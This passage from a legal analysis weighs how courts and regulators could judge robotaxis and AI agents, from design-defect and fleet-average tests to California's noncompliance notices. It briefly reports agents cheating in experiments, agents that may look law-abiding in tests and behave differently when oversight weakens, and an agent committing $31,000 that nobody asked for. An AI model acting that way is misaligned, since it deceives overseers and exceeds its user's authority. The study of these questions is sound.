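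Walker Smith expects claimants to be able to argue that an automated car performed unreasonably because either a human or another automated system would have done better in the same circumstances. These two comparisons can give opposite results. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, judge that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But the car's laser sensor reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, which was enough time to stop. Uber had disabled the automatic braking, and the human operator was watching a television show. The system therefore probably did no worse than a human driver would have, but much worse than the same system would have done with its automatic braking enabled. Uber settled, so no court had to decide which comparison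 should apply.

### When the alternative design is more training

An engineer can draw an alternative design for a wheel and price the extra steel. If the repair for a learned policy is further training, as it may be, the alternative design is a set of numbers that doesn't exist until someone has trained and tested it. A claimant's expert won't usually have the data or computing power to do this, so "they should have trained it more" is weak evidence of a design defect unless the claimant can show what the training would have achieved.

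Better candidates for a working alternative include a written rule that overrides the policy and keeps the car still while a school bus's stop arm is out, and a competitor's system that handled the same situation well. The company's own earlier software may be the easiest to prove. If Waymo's trouble at school buses began with one release, as the company says, the previous release was a working alternative, although the new one may have improved something else.

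A company's repair after an accident also shows what was possible. In February 2016 a Google test car merged into the path of a public bus because the software predicted that the bus would yield. The human test driver made the same prediction and didn't intervene. According to Walker Smith, Google then changed the software so that its cars would be less likely to predict that a bus would yield. The comparison with the human driver favours Google, but the quick repair suggests that a better design was feasible. Federal evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using a later repair to prove a defect, because this could discourage repairs, but allow it as proof that a better design was feasible if the company disputes that.

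Walker Smith points out that an alternative design that changes only a few lines of code may cost close to nothing, in which case almost any avoidable injury would make the existing design defective. That reasoning is weaker for a learned policy, because the developer has to retest everything and any crashes that the retrained policy adds count against the alternative.

Hindsight is a related problem, because after any crash one can imagine a policy that would have avoided it. Walker Smith gives the example of a careless driver who runs a stop sign and hits a car that has the right of way. Nobody would sue the second driver for failing to anticipate this, but if software had been driving the second car, a jury might decide that it should have predicted the danger and swerved. Marchant and Bazzi fear that claimants could make this argument in nearly every crash, so that manufacturers' liability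 rises while the number of accidents falls.

### Geistfeld's fleet test

Mark Geistfeld's proposal to judge a driving system on data from its whole fleet would avoid that result. He reasons that when a fully functioning system causes a crash, its conduct results from the way it drives everywhere, so the circumstances of that crash shouldn't decide the case. If testing before sale adequately shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, the manufacturer has met its duty to design the system reasonably.

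Geistfeld's main reason is safety. NYU Law cites more than 30,000 deaths and two million injuries a year on American roads, mostly from driver error. It describes his concern that unpredictable legal costs could delay cars that would prevent many of these deaths and injuries. He also thinks fleet data can settle questions that would otherwise be very hard for a jury, such as whether software was at "fault". He sees the test as applying doctrines that most states already accept. For the states that differ, he wants NHTSA to write the testing requirement into a federal regulation, so that manufacturers face one standard. Pankey (2023), in *Where Tech Meets Tort*, broadly agrees with the scheme but doubts that NHTSA will adopt anything so comprehensive soon.

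A manufacturer that passes the fleet test would still have to warn consumers that even a properly working system will sometimes crash. Under Geistfeld's unusual method, insurers would use the fleet's data to calculate an annual premium, which the manufacturer would disclose to buyers. A second federal regulation would set out this duty. The premium is a neat way to express risk to someone choosing a car, but it doesn't help a robotaxi passenger who never buys one, or a child in the road.

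The manufacturer would also remain strictly liable for broken hardware, for malfunctions caused by programming errors and, with some limits, for hacking. It could still be negligent if it designed the system to favour its customers over bystanders, and it would be liable for injuries caused by violations of the federal regulations.

The result of Geistfeld's test depends heavily on its exception for programming errors, and learned policies make it hard to tell when that exception applies. Waymo's school-bus fault arrived with a new release, so one could call it a programming error, which would make Waymo strictly liable for any resulting injury. One could equally say that the system was fully functioning and that this was how it drove, in which case the fleet average would protect the company. Someone has to decide which description applies before the test can give a definite answer.

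### A fleet that is safer overall and worse at buses

An example with invented numbers shows how much the tests can differ. A robotaxi fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has 40 injury crashes, where human drivers would have 100. It also meets 20,000 stopped school buses and illegally passes three in every 1,000, compared with one in 1,000 for human drivers. That makes 60 illegal passes a year instead of 20. Assume that one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child, and that each injury causes a loss of $6 million, Walker Smith's figure for the cost to society of a critical injury.

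NHTSA would probably find a defect. Sixty failures is more than a trivial number, the failure rate is higher than that of the broken wheels, and stopping for children is important to safe operation. The agency might have more trouble showing that the risk is unreasonable, because the expected number of injuries is 0.06 a year, or about one every 17 years. But the potential harm is severe and the whole fleet shares the error, so the D.C. Circuit's decisions on small numbers and systematic defects would help. The 60 injury crashes that the fleet prevents are not among the factors listed in the Wheels case or NHTSA's bulletin, although the agency can weigh "other relevant factors".

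A court would decide whether the behaviour is a defect only if a car had injured someone. Suppose the claimant proposes a retrained policy that illegally passes one bus in 1,000. It would prevent 40 illegal passes a year, and so 0.04 injuries, a benefit worth $240,000. If retraining and testing cost $100,000 a year, the existing design is defective under the risk-utility test.

Now suppose that the retrained cars wait longer at obstructions and that other drivers run into them more often. If each additional injury crash costs $200,000, a 1% increase in these crashes adds $80,000 to the cost of the repair, bringing it to $180,000, and the existing design is still defective. A 2% increase brings the cost to $260,000, and the design is no longer defective. Each version would have to drive well over 100 billion miles to reveal a 1% change in this crash rate. Nobody could detect such differences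 on the road, so the verdict would depend on simulation and on whether the jury trusted it.

| Test | Comparison | Likely result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's defect test | Number and seriousness of failures, and comparable products | Defect, with some argument over unreasonable risk |
| Manufacturing defect | The car and its intended design | No defect if the trained policy is the intended design |
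| Warning defect | The product with and without a better warning | No defect as regards the child; possibly one if the developer kept the risk from a separate operator |
| Consumer expectations | What a reasonable consumer would expect at a stopped bus | Probably a defect |
| Risk against utility | The existing policy and a feasible safer one | Defect if the repair costs less than $240,000 a year, including side effects |
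| Geistfeld's fleet test | The fleet's overall crash rate and that of conventional vehicles | Design duty met, if there are enough data |

The fleet passes Geistfeld's test because 40 is less than half of 100, but one year of driving would leave some doubt. If crashes occur independently, 40 crashes in 100 million miles give a 95% confidence interval of about 29 to 54 for the true rate. The fleet would have to drive about 200 million miles at the same rate to bring the upper limit just under 50. The bus figures also need a large enough sample. Three failures in 1,000 encounters could be bad luck, but 60 in 20,000 could not plausibly come from a fleet as good as human drivers.

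### Whether the average should decide

In the example, the injury-crash rate barely measures how the fleet behaves around school buses. If the cars passed ten times as many buses, 600 a year, expected injury crashes would rise only from 40 to about 40.5, and the fleet would still easily meet the injury-crash standard. Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes on automated vehicle safety, calls such concentrations of danger "risk hot spots" in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*. His examples include crashes caused by breaking traffic laws and crashes that disproportionately harm vulnerable groups. Koopman and Widen accept that a fleet should be safer on average, but they would also require companies to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and would ban negligent driving by the computer. Negligence is a standard from the misconduct frame.

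In *Autonomous Vehicles, Technological Progress, and the Scope Problem in Products Liability*, Lemann (2019) objects on legal grounds. Courts have generally declined to hold manufacturers liable merely because an older car lacks the latest safety features, and have also declined to exempt them from liability because a newer car is safer overall. In Lemann's view, product liability exists to give redress to people wronged by a defective product, and the accidents it prevented for others don't cancel that wrong. Walker Smith similarly concludes that, under the risk-utility test, the injuries a system has prevented elsewhere will generally be irrelevant to whether it caused the injury at issue. This seems a more accurate description of existing law than Geistfeld's claim that established doctrine already leads to a fleet test.

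Walker Smith estimates that a statistical comparison with conventional driving could take hundreds of millions of representative miles, and probably many more, which is a lot to require before a company sells anything. Each substantial update then raises the question of whether the earlier miles still count as evidence. Fodouop (2023) instead favours having NHTSA revise its standards after each crash. That would keep the standards closer to the technology but make a company's obligations harder to predict, which is the problem Geistfeld set out to solve.

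The choice of "twice as safe" is also open to dispute. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* discusses a proposal to require a tenfold improvement, and notes that Waymo already meets it if the company's safety figures are right. Under a twofold threshold, such a company could become much less safe before losing its protection. The post also recounts the main argument against high thresholds, made by researchers at RAND, that keeping moderately safer cars off the road while waiting for nearly perfect ones leads to more deaths. Koopman predicts in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that no threshold will satisfy the public, because after each dramatic crash people will ask whether a human would have done better.

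Geistfeld is still right that a court shouldn't judge one response as if an engineer could replace it separately. Retraining one response can alter others, so the fair comparison is between whole policies. But his test compares the car's policy with human drivers, while claimants usually complain that the company could have deployed a better policy. A court could compare the existing version with the best feasible one, counting both the improvement around buses and any deterioration elsewhere. This is the ordinary risk-utility test with side effects included, and it would protect a developer whose only available repair made the cars more dangerous overall.

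Comparing the robotaxis with human drivers is more useful for deciding whether to let the fleet operate at all. In the example, replacing the robotaxis with human drivers would prevent 40 illegal bus passes a year but cause 60 more injury crashes. An official with those figures would have good reason to keep the cars on the road and insist on the repair.

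## Judging the act as misconduct and deciding who answers for it

A person hurt by a robotaxi may not care whether its driving policy is defective as a whole. If a human driver had run the red light, the injured person would only have to show that the driver had failed to take reasonable care, without the analysis of the driving system and proposal of a better design that a defect claim can require. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, the engineer who warns of "risk hot spots", want legislatures to make the same negligence claim available when software is driving (*Winning the Imitation Game*, 2023). Their statute would define a "computer driver" as a legal category and let an injured person sue the manufacturer over any driving by its system that would be negligent in a human.

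### The computer driver

Courts would treat the software as a "computer driver", a legal fiction that would not require them to believe it is a person. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen set the standard of care at that expected of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances. A trial would start with the car's logs, which show what it did. If the jury would find a human negligent for driving the same way, the computer driver was negligent too, and the manufacturer would pay for the resulting harm. Existing rules on shared fault would still apply, so a pedestrian who stepped out without looking might recover less.

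Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a driver who violates a safety statute without an excuse has automatically failed to take reasonable care, so carelessness needs no separate proof. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its owner sleeps in a reclining seat that the manufacturer provided for naps. In their example the police arrest the owner. Koopman and Widen would hold the manufacturer responsible instead, since nobody else can make the system drive better.

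Koopman and Widen's argument rests largely on cost. Proving a design defect in a learned policy may mean paying experts to analyse a system that its own developer can't fully explain. On the Center for Auto Safety's podcast *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, they argued that a settlement for anything short of a catastrophic injury would not cover that expense. They discussed an October 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian after another car had struck her. The robotaxi stopped, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. It takes engineers to work out why the software lost track of her, but a jury needs much less help to decide whether a careful human would have driven off without finding out what the car had hit. In an earlier case, brought by a motorcyclist, General Motors had accepted that its automated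 car owed other road users a duty of care, but the parties settled before a court could rule on the consequences.

Widen and Koopman also want to keep authority over bad driving with the states. If driving software counts only as equipment, that authority moves to the federal government as software replaces human drivers. The new category would prevent this. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, submitted to a House subcommittee, Koopman (2023) suggested a version in which Congress establishes the duty of care and each state applies its own liability law. The boundary problem would remain. A company is unlikely to train a separate policy for each state, so a few large verdicts in California could change how its cars drive in Texas.

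Koopman and Widen's remaining argument is about fairness. Someone who saves a thousand lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A court may consider a good record when choosing a penalty, but guilt depends on what happened in that case. They would apply the same rule to software, so a fleet that halves road deaths would still answer for running a red light.

### How careful the imagined driver is

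The proposal depends on what kind of driver the jury imagines. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, a summary of the work, Koopman (2023) specifies a "reasonable driver" rather than an average one. The difference is large because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

Even without those people, the choice of standard is open to dispute. Waymo compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver who also adjusts to the setting. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* applies both to a crash in Santa Monica, where a Waymo car struck a child near a school. Under Waymo's model, the focus is on how fast the car reacted once the child appeared, while under Koopman's it also matters whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously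 amid the confusion of a school drop-off. A company could therefore win on the first standard and lose on the second with the same evidence.

Engineers have tried to define a careful driver with a formula. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Waymo staff, describes two such models that are now part of a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping. Other researchers compared the models with recordings of real drivers. One model generally reacted to hazards later than the humans did and the other reacted earlier, so an expert witness could choose the model that favoured the client.

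Juries already judge human drivers' negligence without a formula, and courts have never applied the fault requirement very literally. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* quotes an Australian law reform commission, which found in 1984 that the requirement had "lost a great deal of [its] original meaning" in motor accident cases. The law calls a decent driver's lapse negligent without meaning that the driver is a bad person, so extending the word to software is a smaller step than it first appears.

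### The reply from fleet data

Geistfeld and others who would judge the fleet as a whole think this standard punishes a company for its few failures and gives it no credit for the crashes it avoids. According to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, Waymo reported in March 2026 that over 170.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities, and 82% fewer causing any injury. If lawsuits slowed the growth of such a fleet, more people would get hurt.

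Whether they would slow it depends on how much the claims cost. Suppose again that the invented fleet illegally passes 60 stopped school buses a year, and that one pass in 1,000 injures a child at a loss of $6 million. If every family sued and recovered in full, negligence claims would cost the company an average of $360,000 a year. The 60 injury crashes the fleet prevents would have cost far more, $12 million at $200,000 each. Retraining the policy to pass buses only as often as human drivers do would cut the claims to $120,000. The $240,000 saved equals the benefit a court would weigh in a design-defect case, so the company has the same reason to make the repair, and no claimant has to identify it. If the company were instead judged by a fleet average it already meets, retraining would save it nothing.

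But liability for negligence can also lead a company to make the wrong repair. Suppose, as before, that retraining costs $100,000 and makes other drivers hit the waiting cars from behind more often. Courts usually blame the driver behind. If the additional crashes cost $160,000 a year, the repair costs society $260,000 to prevent $240,000 of harm, yet the company is still $140,000 better off because other people's insurers pay for those crashes. Koopman and Widen recognise this danger, describing a fleet that is hit from behind twice as often as human drivers and is never at fault. They want safety figures to include every crash, whoever was to blame.

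Finding fault in the individual case is a cheap and familiar basis for compensating someone, and it gives the company a reason to correct even a rare error. The total number of crashes is a better guide to whether a particular correction was worth making.

### What blame assumes about an offender

A claimant can use the computer-driver standard without proving that software deserves blame. Punishment normally rests on more assumptions about the offender. It makes most sense when the offender understood what they were doing, could have chosen otherwise, will mind the penalty, and is still the same person when it is imposed.

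How much understanding the law requires depends on the offence. In Georgia, a driver's beliefs about the bus hardly matter to a charge of passing a stopped school bus. More serious charges often require proof that the accused knew of a risk and ignored it. Waymo blamed its school-bus trouble on a miscalculation, which in a person would be a mistake about the situation rather than contempt for the rule. Sometimes people at the company, rather than the car, have the relevant understanding. Tesla recalled cars whose software rolled through stop signs, and Widen believes its programmers had decided that this was acceptable.

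*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a set of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a specific purpose. It cites experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. Courts would classify such behaviour as intentional without settling what goes on inside the machine, much as they infer a person's intention from what that person did. People or firms would still be responsible.

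Choice is harder to test. In the equation a = π(s; θ), the situation and the trained numbers fix the action, or at least its probability, so one could say the car never had an alternative. Many philosophers would answer that human choices have causes too, and that what matters is whether a person responds to reasons. A driver who would have stopped if told about the children is a better candidate for blame than one having a seizure. By that standard, a driving policy that can receive a new rule only through a software update is a poor candidate. Agents built on language models are better candidates, since Kouremetis's stricter instructions reduced cheating overall, though not in every model.

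Penalties raise a more basic difficulty. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) observes that the usual ways of controlling a human agent, such as bonuses, fines, loss of a licence, prison and disgrace, all rely on something the person values. AI agents do not by default value money, freedom or reputation. Kolt adds that penalties are meant for problems of motivation, while an AI agent often fails through incompetence, as when a customer-service agent misstates a policy in an unfamiliar case. The cheating experiments complicate the point about incompetence, but they don't show that an agent that tends to cheat would be deterred by fines.

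A human offender also still exists when the punishment comes. For software, an authority would have to decide whether the offender is one car, one release or everything the company calls by the same name. Waymo had replaced the faulty school-bus software before it filed the recall report, so a penalty aimed at that release would have come too late. If the offender were the whole fleet, penalties would build up too quickly. Waymo's cars drive two million miles a week, which would take someone driving 13,000 miles a year about 150 years, and almost anyone would lose their licence if they received 150 years of penalty points in a week. Chatbots and agents are even harder to identify as a single offender, and an agent that can't remember the offence can't learn from the punishment. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) note that an agent's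 behaviour can vary between trials of the same request and that its limited memory restricts how long it can sustain a course of action.

### Deterring a system and retraining it

Engineers do speak of "rewards" and "penalties" when they train a system, which makes it tempting to think of a fine as one more training signal. The two work differently. A threat deters someone who compares b, the gain from breaking a rule, with the probability q of being caught and the size F of the penalty, and who obeys when

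qF > b

The person's values stay as they were, and the threat makes the offence a worse bargain. Retraining changes the policy that makes the choice. In the simplest form, each training step is

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

where L measures how badly the system did in the training situations, ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The system need not expect the bad score, understand it or mind it for the numbers to move. A fine leaves them where they are unless the company decides to retrain.

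A developer could build the deterrent into the system. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that deterrence works on a robot only if the cost of the penalty "is encoded in the algorithm". For a robotaxi, that could mean adding $1,000 per citation to the total the software tries to minimise. With a one-in-ten chance of a citation, the car would then wait behind a school bus only while the delay counted for less than $100. A rule that keeps the car still while the bus's stop arm is out is simpler and much safer. Building in broader deterrents could do real damage, because an agent with its own money would have interests that compete with its user's, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist a shutdown.

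The closest thing to deterring an existing system is putting a warning in its instructions. Kouremetis's strictest instructions combined a threat of automatic failure with a list of forbidden behaviour, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two reduced the cheating. Either way, the warning worked through s, the input to the policy, and its effect lasted only as long as someone kept including it.

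Retraining improves whatever the developer measures, so if that measure counts only the violations that someone noticed, the retrained model may commit violations that are harder to notice. An authority that asks for retraining should therefore test the result on cases that the developer did not use.

### The company as stand-in

A company can at least approximate what the software lacks. Its staff can read an incident report and decide how to respond, it has an incentive to avoid losing money or a permit, and it will usually still exist when the case ends. These are practical reasons to hold the company responsible, even though it wasn't driving.

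Which company should answer is a separate problem. Widen and Koopman choose the manufacturer of the driving system because it controls the system's safety. On the podcast, Widen said the worst possible outcome would be to hold a private owner responsible merely for switching the system on, because the owner can't influence how it drives. Changing Lanes would require whoever applies for a robotaxi permit to accept all liability for driving under the system's control, so that the injured person faces one defendant, and to recover money afterwards from any suppliers at fault. Waymo already accepts responsibility for the driving in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber manages the fleet. The newsletter had once praised Mercedes-Benz for doing the same, until Koopman pointed out that the carmaker had accepted only the liability for defects that the law already imposed on it.

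Deciding who answers for the act is harder when a person shares the task with the machine. Widen and Koopman, in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, divide operation into testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional modes, with rules for when responsibility passes between machine and human. They worry that a manufacturer could escape liability by arguing that the human should have intervened. Critics call a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure a "moral crumple zone". The remote assistant who told a Waymo car in Austin that it was not looking at a school bus with active signals could become one. An investigator would want to know how clear the assistant's video was, and why one wrong answer was enough to let the car proceed.

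### Principals and agents

The law has rules for companies that act through others, and these could fill a gap that Ayres and Balkin (2024) identify in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Much of criminal law, copyright and free-speech law makes liability depend on intention, so a person who acts through a program that has none might escape liability. They propose judging AI programs by objective standards, such as whether the conduct was reasonable, and treating the programs as agents working for human principals. Responsibility rests with the people who design, deploy and use the programs, never with the programs themselves.

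Gabison and Xian write that a company could be liable for negligent selection if it picks an unsuitable AI agent for a job, and for negligent supervision if it fails to watch the agent. It could also be vicariously liable, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs on the job, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Gabison and Xian add that agency normally rests on mutual consent, which an AI agent can't give, so courts would be applying these rules by analogy.

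The analogy no longer fits when the agent does something nobody asked for. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a New York Times case in which a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao compares this agent to an independent contractor, who chooses how to achieve a client's goal. Under this comparison, the user is generally not liable unless he knowingly approved the agent's methods, and responsibility shifts towards whoever supplied an agent that could make such a commitment without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

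If an agent abandons the user's goal, Yao applies the doctrine of frolic and detour, which releases an employer from liability when a worker leaves the job to pursue private business. The worker is still personally liable, but software can't be, so Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective product. Even the proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard consists of features a developer must build, including confirmation before risky actions and logs that nobody can secretly alter. A court that found one missing would be finding something very like a design defect, so Yao's argument starts from misconduct but ends up treating the behaviour as a product defect.

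Yao reports that under a California law, AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomy alone as a defence.

### Duties and punishment for the AI itself

Some lawyers would place legal duties directly on AI agents. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents able to do expert work on a computer will also be able to commit crimes on it, and argues that developers should design them to refuse. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) explains that the law imposes duties on persons, so telling an AI to follow the law is currently like saying that "cows should follow the law". Developers could train agents to do what the law would require of a human in their place, but O'Keefe prefers to give agents actual legal duties without the rights of a person.

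Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that giving AI agents legal duties is legally coherent, and finds precedents in entities that already bear duties without full legal personality. The paper's technical objection is that agents may learn to look law-abiding during tests and behave differently when oversight weakens. If an agent has nothing to lose by breaching its duty, the duty works as a specification, and a breach is evidence that the developer's product did not meet it. The duty could still be valuable, because developers could train for it and courts could compare the agent's behaviour with it.

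In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch asked whether the criminal law could convict an AI. The hardest cases they considered were those where an AI causes serious harm and no individual person is culpable enough to prosecute. They argued that punishing an AI would not be incoherent, since the law already convicts corporations, and that it might express condemnation and give developers and owners a reason to take care. They recommended against it because extending the liability of people would achieve most of the benefits with less disruption.

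Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected in 2017 to making AI systems legal persons, because a company could assign risky work to an artificial person with few assets and leave victims with a judgment against something that couldn't pay. Corporations create a similar risk, but they have people inside them. In an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that every non-human legal person, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, has acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act with no such human behind it, and Rajagopalan concludes that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient to fix that.

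Future systems might change the answer. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, think that treating every AI as an object will eventually strain the law, and that the law may have to treat some advanced systems as persons. They limit this possibility to systems that are "suitably individuated", meaning that we can tell where one system ends and another begins. Three thousand cars running one policy do not obviously meet that condition.

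### One copy and one employee

If a delivery firm tells its 3,000 drivers to pass stopped school buses whenever waiting would make them late, a driver who obeys commits an offence even though the firm caused it, because the law expects employees to refuse such an order. Fining her may do some good. She may refuse next time, her colleagues will hear about it, and the prospect of a penalty gives her a reason to testify against the firm. But the firm is the main offender, and if prosecutors charge only the driver, its instruction will still stand and every new driver will receive it.

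Punishing one copy of a learned policy achieves even less. The copy has no values separate from the policy that could lead it to refuse to break the law, and no information about its punishment reaches the other copies. Its logs may be excellent evidence, but the authorities can demand them without punishing the copy. Taking one of the 3,067 cars in Waymo's recall off the road would remove about 0.03% of the fleet's exposure to school buses, and a company could replace a punished copy of a chatbot with an identical one within moments. Law-following AI is an attempt to recreate the employee who refuses, by training every copy to refuse.

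Removing a copy that differs from the rest, such as a car with a failing sensor, is more quarantine than punishment, and it works whether or not anyone blames the machine. People who have watched a video of a car driving past children may also want that car gone. Officials should be careful about removing the car and doing nothing else, because this lets the company appear to have dealt with the problem, much as a firm does when it dismisses one "rogue" employee but keeps the instruction that employee followed.

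A firm can sometimes prove that an employee was a rogue who defied clear orders and good training. A developer will find it hard to argue this about a learned policy, because the training produced the policy and there is no separate worker who defied it. An operator that rents a model and gives it sensible instructions is closer to the careful employer. If replays show the misbehaviour only under one operator's instructions, that operator should answer for it first, and if it appears under every operator's, the developer should. A citation over one car is then useful mainly as notice to the company that can change the policy. If the company leaves the policy alone after that, it has made its own choice, and its negligence becomes much easier to prove.

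## Issuing citations and setting the penalty

Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 law known as AB 1777 has allowed California police to issue a driverless car a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which resembles a traffic ticket but carries no fine. The company behind the driving system receives the notice and must pass it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless fleets and can restrict or suspend them.

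### California's notice of noncompliance

An officer can issue a notice after seeing an apparent violation of California's Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance. Under the state DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the regulation for commercial fleets, the notice must give the alleged violation, its date, time and location, and the car's licence plate, and confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged. In a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The company then has 72 hours from receipt to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the driving dangerous and asked for priority review.

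An officer who issues a notice without stopping the car must send copies to the company and the DMV. After a traffic stop, only the company has to report the notice to the DMV. A briefing for state legislators, California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), found it unclear how police could check that a company had done so. A company can lose its permit for failing to submit a notice, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), but the DMV would first have to learn that the notice existed.

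Once it has a notice, the DMV can demand sensor data, the braking and steering commands, and camera footage showing what the car was tracking. It can also require the company to list every similar incident, give the software version involved and explain what it has done to prevent a repeat. NHTSA asked Waymo for much the same information, so a notice about one car's misconduct can quickly lead to a search for a defect in the whole fleet. Companies also report their mileage every quarter, so the DMV can calculate notices per million miles, but not per school bus encountered.

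If the DMV finds a problem, it can shrink the fleet, keep it off certain roads, cut its hours or require a test driver in the car. It can also suspend or revoke the permit, normally after 30 days' notice. It can act immediately against an imminent hazard, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that it did so against Waymo in November. A company can ask for a hearing on an immediate order, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV can also immediately suspend vehicles whose driving system is under an open federal recall, so a company can lose permission to operate them because of a defect finding.

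According to the California State Assembly's briefing, a notice carries no specified penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV would do with one. Under California's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the company may contest it. A DMV spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, that the department might restrict or suspend a company's permit if it could not correct a problem or kept breaking the rules. The regulation does not specify how many notices would lead to a restriction or suspension.

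### Why California dropped the fine

AB 1777 originally provided for ordinary citations. Its author, Assemblymember Phil Ting, removed them in August 2024, days before the legislative session ended. According to Mission Local, Ting thought billion-dollar companies would treat tickets as a cost of doing business. The Judicial Council, which runs the state's courts, had also opposed the plan. It wrote that courts enforce traffic fines by methods such as suspending licences and garnishing wages, which do not clearly apply to a manufacturer. It also thought the DMV could alert a manufacturer to a danger sooner than a court could.

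Peter Finn of the Teamsters, a union that represents commercial drivers, complained that the companies would get "a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket". Assemblymember Phil Ting answered that he wanted data to make the road safer, not fines. His office's *Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets* likewise describes the notices as information for adjusting permits.

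The Judicial Council's argument about speed is good. Its argument about collection is weaker, because San Francisco has fined Waymo nearly a million dollars for parking without garnishing wages. Ting's objection applies to small fines, but a larger fine might change a company's behaviour.

California has since added fines for companies that break their duty to send technicians to crashes and stranded cars. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the law, which the governor signed on 30 September and which takes effect in July 2028. A court will be able to impose up to $5,000 for each breach, or up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician.

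Because the larger penalty applies to each car, an error shared across a fleet could be expensive. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. If 100 cars had each blocked emergency crews for long enough, the maximum penalty under the new law would have been $1 million. But a car that runs a red light and drives on still incurs no fine under SB 1246.

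### Texas, Arizona and Britain

Since 2017, the Texas Transportation Code has treated the owner of an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, even if the owner is elsewhere. Police can therefore cite the company that owns the system, and Austin has sent Waymo citations for passing school buses. A 2025 law also requires commercial driverless fleets to hold a state authorisation, which the Texas DMV can restrict or suspend.

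In Arizona, where the driving system counts as the driver, a 2018 executive order required companies, before running cars with nobody inside, to acknowledge that they could receive traffic citations. Police practice took longer to adapt. In June 2024, Phoenix police stopped a Waymo car that had driven into an oncoming lane, and the dispatch record read "unable to issue citation to computer". Such a ticket fines the company but does not by itself require it to look for similar incidents.

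Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or software developer, responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the driving while the system is in control, but still has other duties, such as insuring the car. The regulator can order the company to correct a problem, make it provide redress to people affected, impose a monetary penalty, or suspend its authorisation. The government has aimed to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

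The Act follows a 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. The Commissions thought it unfair to blame a person for a machine's driving, especially because people who only monitor a machine are poor at noticing when to take over. They also thought criminal trials, which focus on individual fault, were a bad way to find out why software had failed and prevent the same failure elsewhere. A company that fears prosecution may say as little as possible. The Commissions preferred the approach of aviation safety, in which investigators put learning from an accident ahead of assigning blame.

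This approach relies on companies being candid. The Commissions therefore reserved the criminal law for companies that withhold safety information or give misleading information. The Act makes the offence more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

### How large a fine should be

Economists have a standard formula for setting a fine, which goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). With a chance of detection q and a fine F, as before, the company expects to pay qF per violation. For it to bear the full cost of the expected harm, h, qF must equal h, so

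F = h / q

A company facing this fine has reason to spend money on prevention until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm. A lower fine leads to too little prevention, while a higher one can lead the company to spend more on avoiding violations than the violations would cost everyone else.

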